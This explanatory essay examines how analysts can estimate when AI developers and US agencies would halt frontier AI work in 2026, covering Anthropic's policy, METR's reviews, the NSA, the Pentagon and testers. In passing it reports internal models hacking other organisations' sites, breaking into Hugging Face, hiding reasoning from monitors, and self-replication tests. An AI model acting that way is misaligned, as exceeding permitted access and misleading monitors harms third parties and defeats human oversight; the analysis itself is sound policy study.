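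Anthropic gave a second reason, which matters more for interpreting its statements. Under the old policy, declaring a level reached could have triggered very expensive precautions or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it. Declaring a level reached now has much smaller consequences for the company. Williams and Freund think being honest about this is better than keeping a commitment the company wouldn't follow, but they worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. The change makes Anthropic's declarations better evidence of what the company believes, but analysts can infer less from them about what it will do.

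Anthropic's chief executive comes closest to stating a danger threshold in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes it is possible to build AI safely, but adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This condition specifies no level of capability and depends entirely on what he and his colleagues believe. He also wants legislation that would slow the whole industry, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Anthropic therefore has at least two thresholds: it would slow down now if others had to, but it would stop alone only if it no longer believed AI could be built safely. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), the company plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of development by 15 January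 2027. The framework may clarify how the two thresholds differ.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both paused training on new models at least once. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) recounts that the two companies disclosed in July 2026 that their internal models had hacked other organisations' sites. They paused training, strengthened their safeguards and largely resumed. This is better evidence than any framework because the companies gave something up. It suggests that an embarrassing incident can lead a company to pause briefly even if it has not declared that a danger threshold has been reached.

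### Staff who would stop sooner

By September 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter. They warned that AI development might accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", and they asked the US government to support international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not specify how. OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the letter, which was easy because it calls for government action and binds no company. Anthropic said that the world would benefit from a lawful and verifiable way to coordinate the pace, and OpenAI's chief scientist wrote of coordinating to slow development "as needed", but neither company introduced a formal pause.

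The letter shows that worry is widespread, but it doesn't reveal anyone's threshold, because people who would halt today and people who would halt in three years could both sign it. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on interviews with more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said that many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their strongest models. According to them, these models had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and the most advanced had sometimes hidden their reasoning or given human monitors a misleading version of it. Some insiders thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether.

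The staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. That would limit misuse by customers, but a model can escape control from inside the company, as happened when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson said Anthropic might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and had already delayed part of the training of one recent model to improve security. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

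Two dozen sources can't show what most employees think at companies with thousands of staff, and people who talk to reporters are probably more worried than their colleagues. Still, 1,300 signatures suggest that many others share their concerns. Several employees told Mills that executives no longer understood how serious the risks were. If they are right, the safety team's threshold may be well below the chief executive's.

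### Two judgments of Anthropic's research threshold

The best-documented disagreement about a threshold is between Anthropic and METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. In a May review, METR (2026) accepted Anthropic's conclusion that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but found the evidence in the company's February risk report inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI would speed up research substantially before automating it fully.

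The next dispute centred on that possibility. Under the July version of its policy, Anthropic reaches the threshold if it observes or expects a doubling in the pace of progress. AI must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues. In its public risk report that August, the company put the speed-up from AI at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, which Anthropic showed to METR. In that version, the company's central estimate was just below double. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but called it plausible that the true figure was more than double.

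METR worked out from the private report that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It thought "roughly 2" would have been more informative than "less than 2". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards "not yet". The two organisations therefore disagreed more about how much of their uncertainty to share with the public than about the facts.

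METR wrote that review as part of a broader eleven-week study from August to October. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR examined performance data for released and unreleased models, computing power, staffing, employee surveys and interviews with about 15 employees. Most of the team concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current speed-up to AI and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

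The estimate is very sensitive to how METR made it:

- The main analysis gives a factor of 1.9, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.
- Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fit the data about equally well.
- Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4.

The METR team said it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. A threshold of 2 is well inside that range, so competent people could reach opposite verdicts from the same data. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded that Anthropic had apparently already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity and had not seen the unredacted report.

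Anthropic changed its wording within days. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared successive versions of the company's prospectus. On 2 November, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, it published a separate document saying that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. On 10 November, the prospectus said that the company had met the threshold. Anthropic based this on how capable it expected future models to be and how fast its research was moving as a whole, not on the performance of the models it already had. The statements of 9 and 10 November are compatible, since the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the direction of the company's research.

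The policy does not require Anthropic to stop training at this point. The company plans to record critical development work, use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems, and test systematically whether its models are aligned. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company had already met one related goal in October, when it completed an automated system for finding ways round its safeguards. The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it cannot commit to them by itself.

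### Why it matters whether a company counts expected progress

A company that waits to observe a doubling will declare it late, because a trend takes time to show up in the data. A simple model shows how late. Suppose that AI multiplies the pace of research by a factor $f(t)$, that this factor doubles every year, and that the company measures its progress over the previous twelve months. The measured factor is

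$$\int_{t-1}^{t} f(s)\,ds=\frac{f(t)}{2\ln 2}\approx 0.72\,f(t).$$

When the measurement reaches 2, the true factor is already about 2.8. The company crossed the threshold between five and six months earlier and has since made slightly more than a year's worth of progress at the old pace. The annual doubling is only an illustration, but the measurement will be too low whenever research is accelerating.

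Two developers with the same written threshold could therefore act at quite different levels of capability if one relied on forecasts and the other on measurements. Anthropic had reason to worry about this, as it admitted in its prospectus that it had previously recognized a significant acceleration only after it happened.

Forecasts are harder for outsiders to check than measurements. Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects from them, and it did not let METR publish some material, including forecasts for future models.

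### When one company gives two answers

A company's statements can also seem to conflict. For example, a developer might report that its AI progress has not sped up significantly, although AI writes most of its code. A month later, one of its executives might tell an interviewer that recursive self-improvement is a major factor in the company's recent gains.

Both statements could be true. If other sources of progress are shrinking, AI could be contributing a lot while the overall rate of progress stays the same. The executive may also mean any help AI gives in building its successors, which is a much weaker claim than the one that alarms governments. Or the situation may have changed within the month.

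If the developer's threshold depends on how much faster progress has become, as Google DeepMind's does, the report is more relevant than the interview. But the interview is a good reason to ask the company for newer figures. Each statement might also please a different audience, because a steady trend reassures regulators and AI that improves itself makes a laboratory sound like a good investment.

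### How much to discount each side

An analyst can discount an estimate because the person who gave it is probably wrong or doesn't really believe it. If the goal is to predict what that person will do, only insincerity justifies changing the number. A safety researcher who is sincere but far too worried will still argue for a halt at the level they gave. Their error matters only for predicting whether they will change their mind later.

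Executives have a reason to understate the danger. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. An executive who concluded that this work was too dangerous would put a great deal of money at risk. But commercial pressure can also lead companies to disclose risks. Investors can sue over risks that a prospectus leaves out, which helps explain why Anthropic's has more than 90 pages of risk disclosures and mentions "existential risks to humanity". A company is therefore likely to be franker about risk in a filing than in a press statement, and a costly precaution is better evidence of its views than either.

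Safety teams have different biases. People who worry about AI are more likely to join them, and Amodei says that many recruits chose Anthropic because of its responsible practices. They spend their days looking for ways in which models misbehave, and see less of how a halt would hurt the company or the country. If the most alarmed researchers resign, however, the remaining team looks calmer although nothing has become safer. A team with these biases can still be sincere. It also has the most direct evidence of anyone, so its estimate is often the best guide to how other people's estimates will change.

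The inquiry into the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 found a similar split. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, wrote in an appendix to its report that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the booster rockets advised against flying in the cold, and their managers overruled them. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. The midpoint of the two estimates on a logarithmic scale, about 1 in 3,200, was much too optimistic. But the managers' estimate was still the more useful one for predicting whether the shuttle would fly. The parallel is imperfect because those engineers had not been chosen for their worries about shuttles.

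Redaction is a different problem, because it limits what outsiders can learn about either group. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses in its opening that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, though METR could say where redactions mattered to its conclusions. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of an earlier review, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), but it did not remove anything.

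Missing evidence could point either way, so it should mostly make an analyst less certain. The August risk report also justifies a small adjustment, because it is a rare case where an outsider compared the private and public versions of a developer's estimate, and the public version sounded more reassuring.

### What surveys add

Anthropic and METR had the same charts to argue about, but experts are much further apart on loss of control itself. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace and colleagues (2025) surveyed AI researchers in late 2023. They asked one group how likely it was that human inability to control advanced AI would cause extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. The median answer was 10 per cent, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to about 19 per cent. They asked another group about the same outcome from AI advances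 of any kind, and the median was 5 per cent. The broader risk can't be less likely than the narrower one it includes, so much of the difference probably comes from the wording.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found two broad camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. Only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to acquire resources and resist being switched off. The least worried experts were the least familiar with such ideas. Learning about the dangers may make people worry, or people who are already worried may read more about them.

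Both surveys drew on people who mostly do not work together. Colleagues at one company share evidence, so an analyst should expect their estimates to vary less than those in the surveys. The correlation formula given earlier corrects for this.

Staff surveys have their own problems. In informal polls in October 2026, Anthropic's employees said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, while METR put the company's overall progress at about twice its old rate. The two figures measure different things. METR had already recommended in May that Anthropic survey more people, offer finer-grained answer options and frame its questions differently. The same advice applies to interviews about thresholds. "When would you stop?" is too vague, so an analyst should ask a safety researcher what the model would have to be able to do, how sure the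 researcher would have to be that it could, and whether the answer assumes that other developers stop too.

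## Gathering the estimates of intelligence agencies, military planners and government testers

Governments usually learn about a new AI model after its developer does, and their agencies look for different things in it. If a spy agency, a defence ministry and a testing centre all call the same model dangerous, they may have different dangers in mind, some of which would never lead a state to halt its own project.

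| Body | What it measures | What it gets credit for noticing | What "danger" usually means |
|---|---|---|---|
| US intelligence analysts | Foreign governments' abilities and intentions | A foreign threat, in time to act | A rival gets ahead, or uses AI against Americans |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Whether a model can find software flaws or break codes | Holes in American networks, and ways into foreign ones | A model defeats American defences, or a rival steals one that could |
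| Pentagon | What AI adds to military power | Anything that could lose a war | Falling behind, or losing access to a tool it relies on |
| US and UK testers | What a model can do in controlled tests, and how well its safeguards hold | A weakness nobody else has found | Help with hacking or weapons and, mostly in Britain, models that escape human control |

Officials search hardest for whatever they would be blamed for missing. An intelligence agency that missed a Chinese breakthrough would probably face an inquiry. It would be blamed less for missing signs that an American company was losing control of its model, because watching American companies is mostly not its job.

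### The annual threat assessment

The latest Annual Threat Assessment, published in March by the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026), devotes about a page to AI. The agencies write that "it is essential to make sure that humans maintain control of the machines". They also want engineers to reduce the risks of autonomy before military and intelligence applications come into wide use. Most of the page is about competition: the advantage of moving first, China's aim of overtaking the United States by 2030, and the use of AI to choose targets in recent wars.

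The AI section does not specify a level of capability at which control would fail, the probability that it will fail, or what the government should do. This is partly by design, since the assessment mainly covers the following year and an analyst who expected trouble in three years would have little reason to include it. The agencies also offer policymakers more detail in a classified setting, which may include a franker estimate.

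Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, used stronger words when she presented the assessment to the Senate. In *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*, Gabbard (2026) spoke of machines that "may threaten to autonomously violate the interests of the American people". This comes close to describing loss of control, and it shows that the idea has reached the top of the intelligence community. But it was only one sentence in a speech that covered many other subjects, including fentanyl and Sudan.

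The president's priorities influence what goes into the document. Gabbard told the senators that it followed the structure of his National Security Strategy. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) found AI far more prominent than in the two previous years. Election interference and disinformation, which officials had discussed at length in 2024, had almost disappeared. By then the administration, which was hostile to work on those threats, had dismantled much of it. If a future edition dropped the sentence about human control, the analysts might still be as worried as before.

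### The NSA as judge and customer

The White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, tells several departments to develop classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the NSA, which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, then consults other officials and decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can volunteer to give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order rules out any mandatory licence. *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (Breaking Defense, 2026) quotes a post in which Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, says a developer can decline to join the programme but cannot refuse the label.

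These tests measure how well a model can hack, not whether it can be controlled. An obedient model would qualify if it were a very good hacker, and a model that deceives its supervisors might not qualify if it hacked poorly. The two are related, since breaking into networks is one of the skills a model would need to escape. Timing is a bigger problem, because the 30 days come shortly before release. By then a model may have been running inside the company for months, long enough for another break-in like the one at Hugging Face.

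The NSA also wants to use the models it judges. "We want access to all the models," its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). The agency was already experimenting with Mythos, which Anthropic had withheld from public release because it was so good at finding unknown software flaws. Officials said the NSA used it to test the defences of American military networks and to look for weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. An agency with that job benefits when developers build powerful hacking models and keep them away from everyone else, so it would probably be quicker to favour a restricted release than a halt.

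The NSA's reaction to a threat to encryption is the best evidence of how it acts when alarmed. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Commerce Department's testers about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause that work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China would steal the results. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin 2026) describes a joint statement on 2 December in which the NSA and two other bodies said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

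The government asked for a halt to one line of research before anyone had done the damage it feared. It did so without a licensing law and did not tell the public for months. VandeHei adds that the government has rejected or pulled back several models. An analyst who relied on the text of the June order would have badly underestimated what the government was willing to do. But none of this shows where the NSA's AI danger threshold lies, because the officials feared what people would do with the mathematics, not that the models would escape.

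The NSA came closer to that subject in May 2026, when it and allied agencies published guidance on AI agents. In a passage quoted by the AI company TinyFish, they told organisations to assume that agents "may behave unexpectedly" and to put containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency. This is sensible advice for a company installing an agent, but the quoted passage doesn't help a government decide when to stop one.

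### What the Pentagon fears

In the defence authorisation act for 2026, Congress told the Pentagon to create an AI Futures Steering Committee. Its tasks include forecasting progress towards artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work), studying rivals' progress and proposing ways to manage the risks. Its report is due in January 2027. If the American military ever writes down a danger threshold, this committee is the most likely to write it, although Congress asked it for forecasts and policy, not for a judgment about when anyone should stop.

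Older Pentagon rules treat control as a matter for commanders. The directive on autonomous weapons, which dates from 2012, requires that people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Its main purpose is to prevent strikes on unintended targets. It also mentions loss of control, but in the sense of an unauthorised person taking over the weapon. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ranked the dangers as clearly as any official has in a published document. He wrote in a strategy memo that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI whose behaviour doesn't fully match what people want from it.

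The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic began soon afterwards. The military wanted to use the company's models for "all lawful uses". Axios' *Scoop* explains that Anthropic insisted on two limits, no mass surveillance and no autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that existing models were too unreliable to choose and attack targets without a person involved. The Pentagon held that the law already limits what the military may do, and that a supplier shouldn't add its own limits.

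When talks failed, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label designed for suppliers through whom an enemy could spy on or sabotage military systems. President Trump announced that all government agencies must stop using the company's products. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge temporarily blocked parts of the government's action.

Anthropic and the Pentagon both wanted the models built. Their dispute was about who decides how the military uses them, not about whether AI is dangerous. The Pentagon feared that a supplier could refuse it something in wartime. One of Anthropic's limits did concern human control, but over individual weapons, which is much narrower than control over the AI system as a whole.

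The Pentagon is also divided. The NSA, which is part of it, kept using Mythos through special arrangements while the department fought Anthropic in court. One official told Axios that "every agency except" the Pentagon wanted the company's products.

In May 2026 the Pentagon's leaders appeared to switch sides. TechCentral.ie's *Division in the White House after Trump scraps executive order on AI* (2026), which retells a Politico report, describes Hegseth and his technology chief, Emil Michael, as the officials who wanted the tightest restrictions on models like Mythos, because they feared China would get hold of the models. By October, observers counted Michael among the officials wary of slowing AI development.

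Both positions follow from fear of China. Someone with that fear will want to restrict access to the best models and keep building better ones. An analyst who had recorded Michael in May as an official with a low danger threshold would have wrongly expected him to support a slowdown in October.

An interviewer can help separate the two fears by asking officials whether they would still want the restriction if no foreign government or criminal could ever obtain the model. Officials who say no are worried about theft or misuse, so the calculation of the state's danger threshold should include only the levels given by those who say yes.

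### Testers in Washington and London

The American tester is CAISSI, a small centre in the Commerce Department that was called CAISI until recently. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that it tests new models before release under voluntary agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI. When the department reorganised the centre in 2025, it told staff to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and did not list loss of control among its examples. The centre's best-known public report, from that autumn, found a security weakness in models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Agents built on them were on average 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions that hijacked their task.

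Britain's AI Security Institute tests whether AI models can do simplified versions of what they would need to do to copy themselves onto other computers, such as obtaining money and computing power. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the institute said that the best models' success rate on these tests had risen from about 5 per cent to 60 per cent in two years. It thought models were still unlikely to copy themselves in the real world. Its testers also found ways round the safeguards of every system they examined.

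These results are the official evidence closest to what an analyst needs, but they show only what a model is capable of doing. An analyst must still judge whether the model would do it, and what success rate should prompt a halt. The institute hasn't published a level at which Britain would act or claimed that it could order anyone to act. The leading developers are American, and the British government couldn't stop their training runs even if all its testers wanted it to.

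The American testers are closer to the developers' own government but have little more power. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the centre has some of the best technical staff in Washington, but nobody in the federal government or the companies has a legal duty to listen to them. Its evaluations seem to have had little influence. Because developers grant access voluntarily, a tester that embarrassed one could lose access to that developer's next model.

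### Whom the American testers answer to

In June 2026 the Trump administration told the centre to stop publishing its model reviews while agencies carried out the new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CNN reported that the centre could not even meet with other agencies. It also described an argument over whether the NSA should take over the testing. Supporters pointed out that the NSA already worked with the centre, while opponents said that only the centre had the right staff and that the NSA's secrecy rules would complicate the work.

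An Associated Press story in November, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), cited two former officials who said the administration had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. The centre had no permanent director. The administration had hired and fired one within days in April, and the next had resigned after a few months. The centre's budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

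Critics feared that the White House would politicise judgments about cybersecurity and biological weapons, and that officials might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the testers more attention and perhaps more money. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre, but said that Trump had set up a "Super Intelligence Force", had asked his science advisers for a report on risks, and would ensure continued American leadership.

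That reply doesn't address the complaint, since nothing in it would prevent an official from softening a test result. It also doesn't confirm that anyone has done so. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) gives a more ordinary account of how the arrangement began. Citing The Information, it reported that six months earlier the commerce secretary had himself invited two White House officials to help manage the centre, and that three of the centre's senior staff would now move to the White House and report to those two officials.

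The move makes the centre's statements less reliable as evidence of what its engineers found. But its staff may now brief people who can act, which would make their private estimates more important for predicting what the United States will do. Because the centre has stopped publishing, its silence about a model is no longer a sign that the tests went well. British results are a useful check when both countries test the same model.

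### Iraq in 2002

A leader would not have to act on a warning from these bodies, even if it were honest and unanimous. Two decisions about war show how leaders use intelligence estimates about a weapon that may or may not exist.

In September 2002, as the Bush administration prepared for a possible war with Iraq, senators asked for a National Intelligence Estimate, the most authoritative joint judgment that American intelligence agencies produce. The agencies wrote it in about three weeks. They concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and most of them thought it was rebuilding its nuclear programme and would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if nobody intervened.

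Much of the nuclear case rested on Iraq's attempts to buy tens of thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes. The CIA and most other agencies believed the tubes were for centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. The government's centrifuge experts, who worked for the Energy Department, thought the tubes suited centrifuges poorly and were probably for artillery rockets, which Iraq had made from similar tubes before. The department still accepted, on other evidence, that Iraq was restarting its nuclear programme.

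The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented more broadly. It agreed with the Energy experts about the tubes and also considered the evidence too weak to show that Iraq was making a comprehensive effort to acquire nuclear weapons.

The classified estimate included both dissents. In the public version, released a few days later, the agencies wrote that "some" specialists thought the tubes were for conventional weapons, but did not reveal that these included the government's own centrifuge experts. They also wrote that all intelligence experts agreed that Iraq was seeking nuclear weapons, although the State Department's bureau had not agreed. Congress authorised the use of force the following week. In March 2003 international inspectors reported finding no evidence that the tubes were for centrifuges, and the United States invaded about two weeks later. American investigators eventually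 concluded that Iraq had not restarted its nuclear programme.

The estimate did little to set President Bush's threshold and was more important for persuading Congress. Weeks before the agencies finished it, his national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, had said on television in early September that the tubes were only really suited to centrifuges. A foreign analyst who knew that the Energy Department had the best experts, and that they doubted the evidence, would have judged the tubes correctly but might still have failed to predict the war.

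A presidential commission reported in 2005 that it had found no case of political pressure changing the intelligence agencies' judgments, though it said analysts had worked in an environment that did not encourage scepticism.

### Iran in 2025

In March 2025 Gabbard told the Senate that the intelligence community believed Iran was not building a nuclear weapon, and that its supreme leader had not revived the weapons programme he had suspended in 2003. She also said that Iran's stock of enriched uranium was unprecedented for a country without nuclear weapons. Israel attacked Iran on 13 June. Four days later, when a reporter reminded Trump of Gabbard's testimony, he answered, "I don't care what she said," and added that Iran had been very close to having a weapon. On 20 June he said she was wrong.

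Gabbard then accused the media of taking her testimony out of context and said Iran could produce a weapon within weeks to months if it decided to finish one. The next day, American bombers struck three Iranian nuclear sites.

Trump and the agencies disagreed about facts, but they were also answering different questions. The agencies had judged whether Iran had decided to build a weapon, while Trump cared about how soon it could have one. Iran's stock of uranium made that alarming whatever the supreme leader had decided, so better intelligence about Iran's intentions might not have changed Trump's mind.

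The dispute returned when the United States attacked Iran again in February 2026. ABC11's *Gabbard questioned on whether Iran posed 'imminent nuclear threat'* recounts that Joe Kent, the administration's top counterterrorism official, resigned over the war, arguing that there had been no imminent threat. Gabbard had written for the Senate that Iran had made no attempt to rebuild its enrichment programme since the 2025 strikes, according to The Independent's *Tulsi Gabbard declines to say whether there was an ‘imminent nuclear threat’* (2026). She didn't read that out, and said instead that Iran had been trying to recover from the damage to its nuclear infrastructure. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Senator Mark Warner accused her of omitting what contradicted the president, and that she said she had been short of time.

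Gabbard also told the senators that only the president can determine what is an imminent threat. Stephen Marrin, who runs an intelligence analysis programme at James Madison University, disagreed. He told Jacobson (2026), in *Gabbard says president, not intelligence community, determines imminent threats*, that judging imminence "absolutely" falls to the agencies. Another of Jacobson's experts noted that presidents of both parties have at times ignored the agencies' findings. Gabbard's answer accurately described who decides on an attack, so a rival who wants to know when the United States would attack an AI project should study the president's beliefs more than the agencies' reports.

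### How far the precedents apply to AI

Detail is lost between expert and leader in almost the same way with AI. Today's AI testers and safety teams are in much the same position as the Energy Department's centrifuge experts were. They know the technology best, but a summary can easily reduce them to "some specialists". An analyst should look for dissents, find out who wrote them, and compare what officials write with what they say in public.

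Iraq and Iran hid their programmes, so American agencies studied them with satellites, intercepted messages and informants. But American AI companies hold most of the evidence about their own models and share it by agreement. The NSA learned about the encryption research because the companies told it. Developers can also withhold evidence, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's report. American agencies rely on spying to learn about Chinese projects, so their estimates of those projects deserve the same caution as their estimates about Iraq's aluminium tubes.

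Relying on a few developers also makes agreement between agencies less informative. If $n$ agencies make errors that have a correlation of $r$ with one another, their average is only as accurate as the average of

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

independent estimates. For five agencies and a correlation of 0.8, that is about 1.2. Five agencies that had all read the same company's test results would be barely more reliable than one. In 2002, similarly, most of the agencies that agreed with the CIA about the tubes had no centrifuge experts of their own. A president may still find five signatures more persuasive than one, so the count can matter politically even when it adds little evidence.

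The leaders in both precedents were readier to act than at least some of their experts. Leaders seem more likely to be the reluctant ones when the decision is whether to halt a domestic AI project. Trump told reporters he rejected an early draft of the June order because he didn't want to do anything that would "get in the way" of America's lead over China. A president who ignores intelligence and starts a war has to defend the decision in public, but one who ignores a secret warning about an AI model can let training continue without announcing anything.

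Officials whose warnings are ignored have more options with AI, though. Kent could only resign, but if the NSA is alarmed, it can talk to developers directly, and some may stop a line of work at its request. The director of national intelligence now also leads the president's AI task force, so the agencies' warnings can reach decision-makers more directly than they could in 2002.

Inspectors could examine the aluminium tubes and visit the factories that used them, but no comparable inspection can settle whether people will keep control of the next generation of AI. Testers can measure a success rate, but experts will keep disagreeing about what it implies, and a leader who wants to continue can usually find a qualified expert who agrees.

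## Applying the method to the United States in 2026

American officials and companies made about a dozen important decisions in 2026 about restricting or supervising the most capable AI models. In most of them, people disagreed and one side lost, so they are good evidence of whose judgment counts. They are weaker evidence of the country's AI danger threshold, because fear of hackers prompted most of them and fear of losing control of the models prompted very few.

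### Anthropic restricts its own model

The year's first restriction came from Anthropic, which withheld Mythos from the public in April because hackers could have used it against critical infrastructure. The company shared the model only with the government and a small group of technology and financial companies, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Officials had known about Mythos since February, according to The Daily Beast's *Secret White House Rift Leaks After Trump’s Sudden U-Turn* (2026), which retells reporting by Politico. They were worried by April, but Anthropic set the limits itself, based on its own estimate of the danger.

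Kahn (2026) reports in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that when Anthropic later wanted to give more organisations access to its model, the White House blocked it on national security grounds. By then OpenAI had GPT-5.5, which was almost as capable as Anthropic's model according to tests by OpenAI and Britain's AI Security Institute. Officials paid much less attention to who received GPT-5.5.

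Capability alone can't explain the difference. One possible reason is that Anthropic itself had raised the alarm. David Sacks, an investor who was Trump's AI adviser until late March, later complained on a podcast that Anthropic's chief executive had "spiked the cortisol level" in Washington, though he granted that the warning had some truth to it. Anthropic was also fighting the Pentagon in court. Even a rival government that knew exactly how capable both models were would have had trouble predicting which one the White House would restrict.

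### The order Trump wouldn't sign

Mythos also set off weeks of negotiation over an executive order. Under the draft, companies could volunteer their most advanced models for testing by national security agencies up to 90 days before release. The Commerce Department wanted to keep leading the testing, and the intelligence agencies wanted to take over. Kevin Hassett, who directs the National Economic Council, suggested that the government license models much as it approves drugs. Susie Wiles, then the White House chief of staff, publicly rebuked him. Anthropic and OpenAI supported the voluntary version.

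On 21 May, while technology executives were on their way to the signing ceremony, Trump postponed the order. Sacks had attended official briefings on it that week and had reportedly said he wouldn't oppose it, but he then telephoned the president. Kahn relays Sacks's argument that voluntary testing would in practice work like a licence and slow companies down, and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, whose companies build competing models, made similar calls. Trump told reporters he was worried about America's lead over China, which is close to what Sacks had been saying.

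Sacks was probably decisive, even though he had left his White House post two months earlier and would not have appeared on any list of officials with authority over the order. If he alone had thought differently, Trump might well have signed it. This is uncertain because Musk and Zuckerberg also called Trump, and either could have persuaded him not to sign.

Some of Trump's supporters disagreed with Sacks. More than 60 of them, including Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon, had just signed a letter urging the president to test and approve powerful models before release. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, published a poll in which 87 per cent of Republican voters wanted the government to be able to block models that threaten national security. A campaign group's poll deserves some caution, but the margin is very large. In May, however, a few people who could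 phone the president had more influence than the letter's signatories or Republican voters.

### The order he signed

One official had told Politico that the order was postponed, not cancelled, and that Trump might change his mind after another conversation. Trump signed a revised version twelve days later, on 2 June. The clearest change was the testing period, which fell from 90 days to 30, though PBS noted that some in the industry had expected a longer one. Sacks had delayed the order and probably weakened it, but the officials who wanted voluntary testing still got it.

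The White House order is a useful test of how far an analyst can get by reading the law. Under the order, the Treasury, the Pentagon (through the NSA) and Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency) lead the work on frontier models. The NSA's director decides which models qualify for early review, but must consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and others. The Commerce Department already runs the government's testing centre, but it has only a consulting role in designing the process, and its officials are not on the list of people to consult about individual models.

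Anyone who relied on this list would have expected Commerce to matter less than the NSA or the Treasury. About ten days later, Commerce forced two of Anthropic's newest models offline.

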